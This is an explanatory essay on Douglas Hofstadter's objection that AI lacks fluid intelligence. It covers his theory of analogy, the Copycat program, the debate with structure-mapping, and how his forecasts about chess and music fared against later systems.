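# Hofstadter's objection that AI lacks fluid intelligence, and how far current AI is from general intelligence

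## What did Hofstadter mean by fluid intelligence?

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, spent decades objecting to most of what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers built. He argued that a program can do something that takes intelligence in a person, such as playing chess or translating a letter, and still lack what makes people intelligent, which is the ability to reshape their ideas to fit a situation they have never met. He called this ability fluidity. The programs he criticised followed a procedure or reproduced patterns from data, and they had no ideas to reshape when the situation changed. Hofstadter thought fluidity gave human intelligence its breadth, so his objection bears on how close machines have come to general intelligence, which is competence across the range of tasks that people can learn, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with that competence would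 be an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. He became famous with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about how a self can arise in a brain whose parts have no self. His interest in the question began with his youngest sister's brain damage. He told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview, that their parents bought a book about the brain, which made him see that a physical object was responsible for everything a person thinks and feels.

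Hofstadter learned to program at fifteen. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that composed sentences by taking random paths through a network of grammatical rules and filling the slots with random nouns and verbs. Many of the results were funny, and some sounded fairly meaningful. He wondered how these sentences differed from his own. His answer, which he worked out in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently and over a long time, which the words in his program didn't do.

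### Rigid machines and fluid thought

On the computers of that period, Hofstadter told Kim, the slightest typing error "completely ruined your program". Even a program that ran might do the wrong thing, because the programmer had not specified exactly what they wanted. He came to think of AI as the art of making rigid systems act as if they were fluid.

The introduction to *Gödel, Escher, Bach* lists eight abilities that Hofstadter considered essential to intelligence. An intelligent being responds flexibly to situations and takes advantage of lucky circumstances. It makes sense of ambiguous or contradictory messages and recognizes which parts of a situation matter most. It finds similarities between situations despite their differences, and differences despite their similarities. It builds new concepts by recombining old ones, and it comes up with new ideas. None of these abilities is specific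 to one subject or skill. A chess program that only searched through moves could beat every human player without having any of them.

Hofstadter argued in the book that for a machine that only follows rules to do any of this, it must have rules on many levels, with some rules changing others. Flexibility would come from their enormous number and layering. He objected to the programs people had actually written, and unlike some critics, he never held that machine understanding was impossible in principle. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, which the blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes at length, he called the brain "a very complicated kind of machine" and dismissed as "facile nonsense" the philosophical view that silicon cannot carry meaning.

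An example Hofstadter gave in Quartz's *Q&A* in 2017 shows what he meant. He was driving from Bloomington, Indiana, to give a talk in Chicago when the traffic stopped dead. Some drivers were crossing the grass strip to turn back and look for smaller roads, and some of their cars had got stuck in the mud. He had to decide whether to risk crossing too, and how far over the speed limit to drive if he waited and the road cleared, since he would then be badly late. He also had to consider whether he could phone ahead to say he would be an hour late, and how much the lecture mattered. Hofstadter considered all of this part of driving. Unlike a chess player, who has everything relevant on the board, he had to work out for himself that the mud, the audience in Chicago and a telephone all belonged to the problem.

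Hofstadter thought fluid intelligence was centrally about working out what kind of situation one is in. Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, sums up the theory as "seeing as". A reader sees a scrawl as the letter A, whatever the handwriting. A grandmaster sees a weak bishop on the board, and someone in a meeting sees it as a case of the emperor having no clothes. The concept in the last example comes from a story about a naked king, but it stretches far enough to fit the meeting.

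Psychologists use the phrase "fluid intelligence" for something narrower. Raymond Cattell introduced it in 1943, together with its counterpart, crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new reasoning problems without relying on learned knowledge, as when someone completes a pattern of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallized intelligence draws on what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary. Cattell's idea of fluid intelligence overlaps with Hofstadter's, because both cared about what people do when they can't rely on habit. But Cattell meant a quantity that tests measure and that varies from person to person, while Hofstadter was describing how concepts behave in any ordinary mind.

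Cattell and Hofstadter also treat knowledge differently. Cattell wanted to set it aside, and in 1949 he produced a test meant to exclude the influence of culture, which later scholars have found very hard to do. Hofstadter's driver relies throughout on knowledge about mud, speeding and the patience of audiences, and the fluidity lies in how he uses it. A machine could therefore do well on abstract shape puzzles and still be rigid in Hofstadter's sense, or do badly on them and be fluid about subjects it knows well.

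### The machines in question

Most of the systems that Hofstadter attacked before about 2010 ran on rules that people had written by hand. Current AI uses neural networks, which Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who built the analogy-making program Copycat with Hofstadter, explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain, with simple units, called artificial neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each layer transforms the numbers and passes them to the next, and the last layer gives the output, such as the breed of the dog in the photograph. What the network does depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between units. A separate training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer, computes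 which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts each of them slightly.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained this way on text. It receives a passage and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Mitchell's example, the passage is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. To turn such a network into a chatbot, companies train it further on conversations and on the judgements of human workers, who pick the best of several replies.

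A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and adjust its weights to favour the kinds of working that ended in correct answers. The model can then try an approach, find a mistake and start again in its written steps before giving an answer.

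These chatbots do not have the brittleness that Hofstadter encountered around 1960. A typing error in a question rarely affects the answer. The underlying arithmetic is still rigid, but by his reasoning that does not rule out fluidity, because he held that neurons are rigid too and that fluidity appears at a higher level. It is harder to determine whether the flexibility that users see on the screen goes any deeper.

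### The ELIZA effect

Hofstadter had long had reason to distrust what users see. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's typed sentence for certain words and patterns and inserted parts of the sentence into a stock reply. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.2*, reproduces its best-known conversation. A woman types that her boyfriend made her come, and the program repeats the clause with "my" and "me" changed to "your" and "you". When she mentions her mother, it prints a request to hear more about her family. If ELIZA found no match, it could reply with a stock phrase like "Please go on". Weizenbaum was disturbed to find his secretary consulting the program as if it were a person.

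Hofstadter's 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* defines the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together (quoted in Dillon 2019, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*). He worried mainly about experts. In passages from the book collected in *CCM*, a set of reading notes, he complains that even professional cognitive scientists failed to distinguish what a program had done from what people do, as long as the two looked somewhat alike. His own group chose very small problems for its programs, partly so that nobody could make grand claims about them.

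The ELIZA effect describes how people react to programs, though, so it can't show whether a particular program understands. Feeling understood by a chatbot is weak evidence that it understands, because people felt the same about ELIZA, but the chatbot may still work differently from ELIZA.

### Four claims in one objection

Hofstadter's case includes at least four arguments, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence. He rarely separated them, and he emphasized different ones over the years.

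One claim is about behaviour, that programs fail on unfamiliar cases. Experimenters can test it by changing a problem in a way that would not trouble a person. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the fruit doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. They failed at one of the eight abilities, telling what matters from what does not. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the claim about behaviour needs testing again with each generation.

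The mechanism claim is that no concepts lie behind a program's words. In 1995 Hofstadter criticized a program called SME, which admirers credited with discovering an analogy between heat flow and water flow. In a passage that *CCM* reproduces, he replied that a computer that makes an analogy about water must at least know what water is, that it is liquid and wet. SME had only matched two sparse data structures whose labels were spelled like English words. Consistently replacing every label with a nonsense syllable would not have changed the match. He made the same charge against machine translation in the 2018 *Atlantic* essay that beSpacific's *Commentary* excerpts, where he argued that the field had always tried to "decode" language without worrying about what understanding is.

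Good performance does not refute the mechanism claim. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter asked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" His point was that the victory of IBM's chess computer explained nothing about how people see a chessboard. Judging the claim requires looking inside the system, which researchers can do with neural networks. Somers recounts how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found groups of artificial neurons that become active for particular concepts. When its researchers turned up the group for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude gave a user a recipe for chocolate cake that included a cup of warm seawater. Neither ELIZA nor SME had such structures. Their presence in Claude makes it much harder to argue that there is nothing behind the words, though it remains an open question whether they amount to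 knowing what a bridge is, in the sense Hofstadter demanded for water.

His claim about distance was a forecast. As a young man he expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and never to surpass it, like a curve that flattens out just below a line. By the time he spoke to Quartz in 2017, he doubted this. A year later he still called machines that could translate jokes and novels "extremely far away", though he added that this was at least what he fervently hoped. His claim about mechanism could still be right if this forecast proved wrong, because machines might match human abilities in a quite different way.

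Finally, Hofstadter claims that the machine has no selfhood, no "I." His everyday example, in the interview with Kim, was a pharmacy's automated phone line that responds "Gotcha" when a caller asks for a refill. It talks as though someone were there, but he had no sense that anyone was. In a 2025 letter that Marcus printed in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death, and that chatbots' talk about their own consciousness struck him as empty. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about this. The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues more generally in *Proust among the Machines* (2019) that whether a machine is intelligent is a separate question from whether it feels like anything to be that machine.

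Evidence on one of the four claims need not settle the others. If a model solves unfamiliar problems, that is evidence against the behaviour claim but doesn't bear on the claim about selfhood. A model that fails the kiwi problem may still have concepts but apply them badly, as people often do. Hofstadter himself has separated the claims. In the same year as that letter, he also told Somers that one could say the models "are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way".

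Hofstadter's theory does, however, connect what a machine can do with what it is like inside. He argued to Kim that where there is meaning there are ideas, where there are ideas there is thinking, and where there is thinking there is some degree of consciousness. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that machines will translate jokes and novels well only once they are "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". That claim is testable and could turn out to be wrong. If a program with no emotions or experiences translated a novel superbly, Hofstadter could still be right that it had no self, but he would have been wrong that the translation required one.

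## How does fluid thinking work, on Hofstadter's account?

When Hofstadter complained that programs had no concepts behind their words, he had in mind a theory of concepts that he set out in a 2001 essay, which appears among the extras to his *Presidential Lectures*. Researchers had usually treated analogy as one technique for solving problems, as when a student adapts a worked example from a textbook to an exercise. Hofstadter thought this view was far too narrow and called analogy "the very blue that fills the whole sky of cognition".

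### Concepts as bundles of analogies

One of his examples is the word "shadow". People say that the Oregon desert just east of the Cascade mountains lies in their rain shadow. After a snowfall, someone could call the green circle under a tree a snow shadow. A young woman who joins her school's swimming team may swim in the shadow of her mother, who swam at the Olympics. Hofstadter also suggests that a war casts a shadow over later generations, because the people who died in it had no more children. Some of these uses are standard English and some he made up, and he sees no sharp line between them. On his account, the concept of a shadow consists of such comparisons, and it grows whenever someone applies it to a new case.

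Thinking means moving from one bundle to another, and each move requires an analogy. Suppose someone reads a report about one group violently driving another out of a region, and the phrase "ethnic cleansing" comes to mind, though it isn't in the report. Hofstadter calls this high-level perception. It doesn't depend on sight, since the same phrase could occur to someone who heard the report or read it in Braille. It is also an analogy, because no new event matches the earlier ones exactly and the reader has to stretch the concept a little to fit.

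A single memory can serve as a concept too. Hofstadter's research group at Indiana, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, draws no distinction between remembering one event and having a concept of many similar events. In an example from Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), a friend tells you that her flight from Boston was four hours late and the airline lost her four bags. You reply that the same thing happened to you, thinking of a two-hour delay in Adelaide and two lost bags out of three.

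Hofstadter developed the theory with the French psychologist Emmanuel Sander in their book *Surfaces and Essences* (2013). Its thesis, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013), is that thought requires concepts, which in turn require analogies. They wrote the book in both French and English and regarded both versions as originals, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander* (2013). Working in two languages suited the argument because languages often divide up situations differently. For instance, English distinguishes "shadow" from "shade", but many languages don't.

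If every act of recognition counts as an analogy, though, then analogy is at the core of thought partly by definition. Hofstadter admitted in the 2001 essay that his view might be overly ambitious and even "somewhat wrong". His more substantive claim is that a child recognizing a dog and a physicist comparing an atom to the solar system use the same mechanism. To make that claim testable, he needed to describe the mechanism in enough detail for a computer to run it.

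### Slippage under pressure

The mechanism has to bring unusual ideas to mind when people need them and mostly keep them away otherwise. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, describe hosts waiting for a friend who is late for dinner. At first they assume he hit traffic or can't find parking. After an hour they check the calendar in case they have the wrong night. After two hours they call the police and the hospital, and start to wonder whether they only dreamed that they invited him. All of these explanations were available from the beginning, but it would have been crazy to take the last one seriously after five minutes.

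Hofstadter and Mitchell called the force behind such shifts "pressure", and the shift from one concept to a related one "slippage". They studied both in puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change in the same way? Nearly everyone answers ijl, because the last letter moved one step forward in the alphabet. Someone could answer ijd, taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with d", but few people find that convincing.

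Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, then pose a harder puzzle: if aabc changes to aabd, what should happen to ijkk? Moving only the last letter gives ijkl, which ignores the double k. Most people prefer ijll, which they reach by letting "letter" slip to "group of letters". Some are still bothered by the double a in aabc. They match aa with kk, which sits at the opposite end of its string, so they match c with i. They then read ijkk from right to left, so its letters run backwards through the alphabet, and they replace i with the letter before it in the alphabet to get hjkk.

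The same reversal applied to plain ijk would give hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell consider downright bizarre. Nothing in that puzzle gives a reason to read backwards. For them, fluidity includes not slipping concepts without a reason, so a program that slipped them at random would not be fluid.

### How Copycat works

Copycat, which Hofstadter and Mitchell began in 1983, is a program for solving these puzzles. It keeps its permanent knowledge in the Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts that include the letters of the alphabet, a few small numbers, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation, a number that represents how relevant it currently is. A concept gains activation when the program finds an instance of it in the puzzle. The concept passes some of that activation to its neighbours, and the rest gradually fades.

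The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one slips to the other. The lengths of the links change during a run. Many links carry a label that is itself a concept. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between "successor" and "predecessor" and the link between "left" and "right". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shrink together, so one reversal makes others more likely.

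Every concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, which is roughly how far it is from anything directly visible in the puzzle. The letter a is shallow, "successor" is deeper and "opposite" is deeper still. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so once the program has found a use for them, they influence the run for longer. They also resist slipping because, as Hofstadter and Mitchell's motto puts it, "Deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies."

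The program holds the puzzle in the Workspace, a kind of short-term memory. At the start, the Workspace contains only letters, with no relations between them. As it runs, the program adds bonds between neighbouring letters, joins bonded letters into groups, and builds bridges between letters or groups that play similar roles in different strings. It also writes a rule describing the change from abc to abd.

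Small pieces of code called codelets do all this work, and no central procedure directs them. Some are scouts, which estimate whether a bond or group is worth building, and others build or destroy structures. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency that sets its chance of running next. Some look for anything of interest, while active concepts in the Slipnet add others that look for more instances of those concepts. For example, once the program has found one successor bond, it becomes more likely to look for another.

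Copycat picks the next codelet at random, with the odds weighted by urgency, so promising lines of exploration advance quickly and unlikely ones still get an occasional try. Hofstadter and Mitchell rejected always running the most urgent codelet because a few urgent codelets could then shut out many less urgent ones indefinitely, even if those together strongly supported another reading of the puzzle.

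The amount of randomness depends on a variable called temperature, which runs from 100 down to 0. It falls as the program builds structures that fit together and rises when they break up. If one letter deserves twice as much attention as another, a codelet is twice as likely to pick it at a middling temperature. The odds are nearly even at a very high temperature and much greater than two to one at a very low one. The program therefore explores widely when it has found little structure, and focuses on one reading as that reading becomes coherent.

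In their 1989 paper *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter justify this design with a problem from mathematics. A gambler faces a slot machine with two arms and doesn't know how often either pays. The best strategy is to keep trying both arms but increasingly favour the one that looks better as evidence comes in. Copycat treats possible readings of a puzzle as arms of such a machine.

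### Changing xyz

The purpose of the temperature is clearest in the puzzle that asks what xyz should change to if abc changes to abd. It is just like the ijk puzzle, except that z has no successor. Most people get around this by answering xya, as if the alphabet were a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell made Copycat's alphabet end at z to see how the program would deal with an impasse.

The 1989 paper follows one run. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets build a bridge from c to z, since both letters are at the right-hand end of their strings, and the temperature drops to 76. As successor bonds appear in one place, codelets look for them elsewhere, and a competing proposal to read z and y as a step backwards fails. Soon the program has grouped both abc and xyz as strings that run forward through the alphabet from left to right, matched a with x, b with y and c with z, and written the rule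 "Replace rightmost letter by successor". The temperature is now almost zero.

The program then tries to apply the rule but can't, because z has no successor. A low temperature evidently means only that the parts of a reading agree with one another, and the reading may still fail to produce an answer.

The failure raises the temperature back to 100. Structures now break more easily, and the bridge between a and x is one of those that break. Because z caused the failure, the concept Z becomes highly active in the Slipnet. It activates "last in the alphabet", which activates "first in the alphabet". Neither had seemed relevant before. After several failed attempts at rebuilding, the program builds a bridge from a to z, which requires two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". On most runs, the program either never builds this bridge or soon destroys it.

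In this run the program keeps the bridge and changes the rest of its reading to match. It starts to treat xyz as a string that runs from right to left and descends the alphabet, and the temperature falls to 60. If a goes with z, then c must go with x, and "successor" slips to "predecessor". The translated rule is to replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor, so the program answers wyz.

Copycat rarely gave this answer at the time. The 1989 paper reports that the program more often gave one of the three other answers below, each of which follows from a different rule.

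| Answer | Rule as applied to xyz |
|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| xyz | Replace every c by d (there is no c, so nothing changes) |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor |

None of these is a mistake, since the puzzle has no official solution. Mitchell considers xyd more reasonable than ijd was in the first puzzle, because the obvious answer isn't available here. But xyd depends on the letter d, which is an accident of the example, and xyz comes from reading the rule so literally that it changes nothing. The answer yyz switches ends but doesn't also switch direction.

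The answer wyz preserves something more abstract. The string abc begins at one end of the alphabet, and the letter farthest from that end moves one step farther away. In wyz the same thing happens at the other end. The slippages are also related, because each swaps a concept for its opposite. Mitchell reports that many people regard wyz as a real insight, whether or not they thought of it themselves.

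This is still a judgement of taste, and Mitchell concedes that she may not convince someone who truly prefers ijd to ijl. She jokes that tigers would have eaten such people in the Pleistocene, but she argues seriously that people evolved to make analogies that affected their survival, and that this ability carries over to puzzles where nothing is at stake.

### A pattern hidden in mrrjjj

In another of their puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change mrrjjj in the same way. Most people answer mrrkkk, replacing the whole group of j's with the next letter. The letters m, r and j are not consecutive in the alphabet, as a, b and c are, but their groups have lengths of one, two and three. Someone who notices this can lengthen the last group to four and answer mrrjjjj.

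By default, Copycat is unlikely to consider length. In a run that Mitchell describes, the program first grouped the two r's and the three j's. It then treated the single m as a group of one, which was very unlikely at the outset but fitted the other two groups. That made length relevant, and the program connected the lengths 1, 2 and 3 in the same way as the letters of abc. It answered mrrjjjj, with a final temperature of 11.

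Mitchell ran this puzzle 1,000 times. Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. However, the final temperature averaged 21 for mrrjjjj and 43 for mrrkkk, so the rarer answer was much more coherent by the program's own measure. About 650 runs reported in the 1990 paper had a similar result, with averages of 14 and 42. Mitchell and Hofstadter concluded that an answer's obviousness is independent of its elegance. The program produced nine different answers in those runs, and the strange ones, such as drrjjj, were very rare.

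These figures show that the program can reach an unlikely idea without spending most of its time on bad ones. They are weaker evidence about people. Mitchell and Hofstadter warn against strictly comparing the frequencies with those of human answers, since the program wasn't meant to copy the particular methods people use on letter strings. The temperatures also depend on conceptual depths that the programmers chose. They gave high values to concepts such as "opposite" because, in their experience, the best insights in many puzzles came from them. Copycat's high ratings of elegant answers therefore partly reflect the programmers' own taste.

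### The dispute with structure-mapping

Copycat's main rival came from the psychologist Dedre Gentner and the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus. Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, holds that an analogy matches the relations within one situation to those within another. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, illustrate the theory by comparing people in subway tunnels with electrons in a circuit. A person and an electron have little in common, but a barrier slows the flow of people much as a resistor slows the current.

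SME, the program that Hofstadter said does not know what water is, implements this theory. Its input describes each situation as a set of labelled objects and relations. SME proposes matches between them and excludes any combination that pairs one object with two others. If it matches two relations, it must also match the things they relate, so matching "barrier slows people" with "resistor slows electrons" also pairs barriers with resistors. It ranks large systems of connected relations above isolated resemblances. Once it has chosen a mapping, it can carry over a fact from the first situation that was missing from the second.

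David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that by the time SME starts, the programmer has already done the perceiving. Someone had to decide that the barrier mattered but the colour of the tunnel walls didn't, and to describe the subway and the circuit in matching terms. They argued that people are still working out how to describe a situation when they compare it with another, because the comparison affects what they notice. Copycat's run on xyz illustrates this. The program first described xyz, sensibly, as a string climbing from left to right, and reversed that description only after connecting a with z. If it had been unable to change its first description, a person would have had to supply the second.

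Forbus, Gentner, Markman and Ferguson (1998), in *Analogy Just Looks Like*, rejected the demand that a single model build descriptions and map them in one indivisible operation. They in turn criticized Copycat for knowing about only one field. They argued that the most striking thing people do with analogy is apply ideas worked out in one field to another. A program limited to one field can't do that, and its success may depend on peculiarities of the small world it was written for.

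Hofstadter and Mitchell had anticipated part of this. They intended "successor" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a string like abc to stand for a family or a workplace. The boundary between one field and another is also somewhat arbitrary. The step from letters to lengths in mrrjjj is a transfer of the kind that Forbus and colleagues had in mind, but a very small one, because the programmers had already put both ideas into the Slipnet and linked them.

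I think each side was right about the other's program. SME could compare very different subjects because people had prepared the descriptions, and Copycat could revise its own descriptions because it dealt only with letters. Later work on structure-mapping has somewhat reduced the reliance on descriptions prepared by people. Donvito and Lieto describe CogSketch, which represents the objects in a user's drawing and the spatial relations between them, then passes the result to SME. Researchers have applied it to visual puzzles used in intelligence tests. It still takes the labels for its objects from a ready-made catalogue of concepts, but it suggests that a program can do some of the describing itself and keep a separate mapping stage.

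A direct comparison would have helped, but the programs were not tested on the same problems. Burns and Holyoak (1994) compared Copycat with ACME, another model of analogy, and found the two hard to evaluate because their designers had built them for different problems. Structure-mapping has since become the more common reference point. Donvito and Lieto write that researchers often use it as the standard theory of analogy, and their comparison covers SME, CogSketch and several language models but not Copycat.

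### Sixty concepts, written by hand

The most serious criticism of Copycat is that its designers wrote the concepts in its Slipnet themselves. Hofstadter complained that people had supplied SME's understanding in advance, and a similar complaint applies to Copycat. It works out for itself that length matters in mrrjjj, but its designers gave it the idea of length and the knowledge that groups have lengths. It also doesn't learn from experience, since every run begins from the same initial state.

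Hofstadter and Mitchell defended the small domain by comparing it to physics. Physicists began by studying motion without friction because friction hides the basic laws, and the letter strings were meant to be a frictionless world for concepts. This is a fair reason to start small, but the number of concepts may be a large part of the difficulty rather than a complication to set aside, as friction was. When Hofstadter was stuck in traffic on the way to Chicago, he had to pick out the telephone from everything he knew about the world. Random exploration can work in a network of 60 concepts, where even an unlikely concept has a reasonable chance of coming up, but it could fail in a network of a hundred thousand.

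Nobody has shown that Copycat's design would work in realistic situations, which need far more concepts. Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that this "remains to be demonstrated", though she expected the design to work. She pointed to two related programs, Tabletop, which made analogies between objects on an imaginary café table, and Letter Spirit, which recognized and designed letters in different styles on a simplified grid. James Marshall's Metacat added a way for Copycat to monitor its own actions. All of these programs stayed within small, simplified domains, as did a planned extension to the visual puzzles known as Bongard problems.

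In *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project* (2018), Huang found the same limits when rewriting the program. Extending the handmade codelets and Slipnet to other subjects would take a lot of time, and the Workspace was hardwired for letters. Huang suggested that a program might learn the Slipnet from experience, but had no solution for the Workspace. In May 2023, 22 years after Mitchell's paper, her *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* still described a project to develop the Copycat design further, partly by combining it with a system for understanding visual situations.

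Copycat therefore supports a modest version of Hofstadter's theory by showing that a machine made of simple, rigid steps can abandon a failed interpretation and find a more abstract one. It doesn't show that human thinking works this way, let alone that a machine has to be built like Copycat to be fluid.

In 1995, Hofstadter and Mitchell argued that slippage is a jump from the core of one concept to the core of another. They concluded that nothing corresponded to slippage in neural networks that spread each concept over many units, because concepts in those networks had no cores. They also pointed out that the Slipnet returns to its normal shape after a puzzle, whereas a neural network that adapts by changing its weights has no tendency to change back.

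Neither argument transfers easily to current language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a question. Only the activity inside it changes with the text, so it can adjust to one context and start afresh in the next. Hofstadter and Mitchell also allowed that an explicit name attached to a diffuse concept could do the job of a core, and a language model has a name for almost everything. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can use those names to get from "successor" to "predecessor", and researchers have since tested language models on the same kind of letter strings.

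## Were his expectations about chess, music and self-reference right?

Hofstadter published some of his expectations about machines in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, long before anyone gave letter strings to a language model. One chapter ends with "Ten Questions and Speculations" about AI, which he offered as personal opinions that might well change. One of them concerns chess and another concerns music. A third expectation, which runs through the whole book, is that a mind depends on its ability to refer to itself.

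### Chess

Hofstadter expected that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Asked to play, one might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an overview of what one is doing, including the ability to "jump out of the system". People can step back from a game and ask whether their approach is wrong, or whether to play at all. Hofstadter thought that once a program could do this, nobody could confine it to chess.

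IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong about chess. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered and won the match. In May 1997 its successor won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. This was the first match Kasparov had ever lost, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*. He resigned the last game after only 19 moves, Weber reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (1997). For each legal move, Deep Blue considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored the final positions and chose the move that led to the best score. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), it could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could weigh a few dozen before he had to move.

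The program had no overview of anything. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, points out that it couldn't have told anyone what checkmate is. Nor could it have said whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after the first game between Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1996. In a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought", and that he now realized it doesn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In 2007 he admitted he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat a champion.

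He was right that superb chess doesn't require general intelligence. His other conclusion, that a chess computer reveals nothing about how people see a chessboard, is truer of Deep Blue than of some later engines. One of these, Leela, is a neural network that plays at close to a superhuman level without searching through moves. It takes in the 64 squares and scores the legal moves. Researchers have found that its internal activity encodes tactical continuations as well as the positions of the pieces. This is at least a little like what a grandmaster sees at a glance. But Leela can only play chess, so it contradicts his 1979 forecast just as Deep Blue did.

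Programs that could talk about poetry came later, and at first they played chess badly. When Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for language models in August 2025, The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the play "woeful". Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on a low-effort setting, had an Elo rating of 758, roughly that of a novice.

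The models have improved quickly. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported a significant gain from one generation of its Gemini models to the next. By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reported ratings far above a novice's. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of varying strength, and the researchers converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site.

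| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN (a language model joined to Leela) | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The two studies used different opponents and scales, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, but the best general models now play chess like strong amateurs. A median grandmaster could still expect to win about 95 percent of the points against Gemini.

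Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN to explain its moves as well as choose them. They gave a small language model access to Leela's internal activity and trained it on chess questions, then repeatedly on its own improved analyses. QUEEN plays much better than the general models but is worse at talking about chess. GPT-5.6 Sol graded, on a five-point scale, how well each model's explanations used ideas such as forks and pins. It gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. A model's grade for its own work may be biased, but Gemini also beat QUEEN. Hofstadter had expected the abilities to win at chess and to discuss things to arrive together, in one program. They arrived decades apart in separate programs, and QUEEN, which was designed to have both, still combines them imperfectly.

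### Music

In 1979 Hofstadter expected that a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He accepted that programs might produce forgeries, which copy the surface patterns of earlier music. But to compose as Chopin or Bach did, a program would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it. He called it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap desktop music box might produce the pieces those composers would have written had they lived longer.

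In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by a program called EMI, short for Experiments in Musical Intelligence. David Cope, a music professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz, had begun work on the program in 1981. Hofstadter knew the 50 or 60 real mazurkas very well, and he sat down at the piano certain that nobody could fool him. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he recalls that he was "truly shaken". He noticed a few glitches but found the piece nostalgic, slightly Polish and not at all plagiarized. He might not have believed it was a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

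EMI's method made this worse. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces it to two steps, chopping up existing pieces and reassembling them. In the new piece, each voice must flow from moment to moment much as it does in the source pieces, and each fragment must occupy a similar place in the whole as it did originally. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece must fit its neighbours and its picture must make sense where it lies. The full program was much more intricate, but he found nothing radically new in its basic principles. He would have paid it little attention if he had only read about it.

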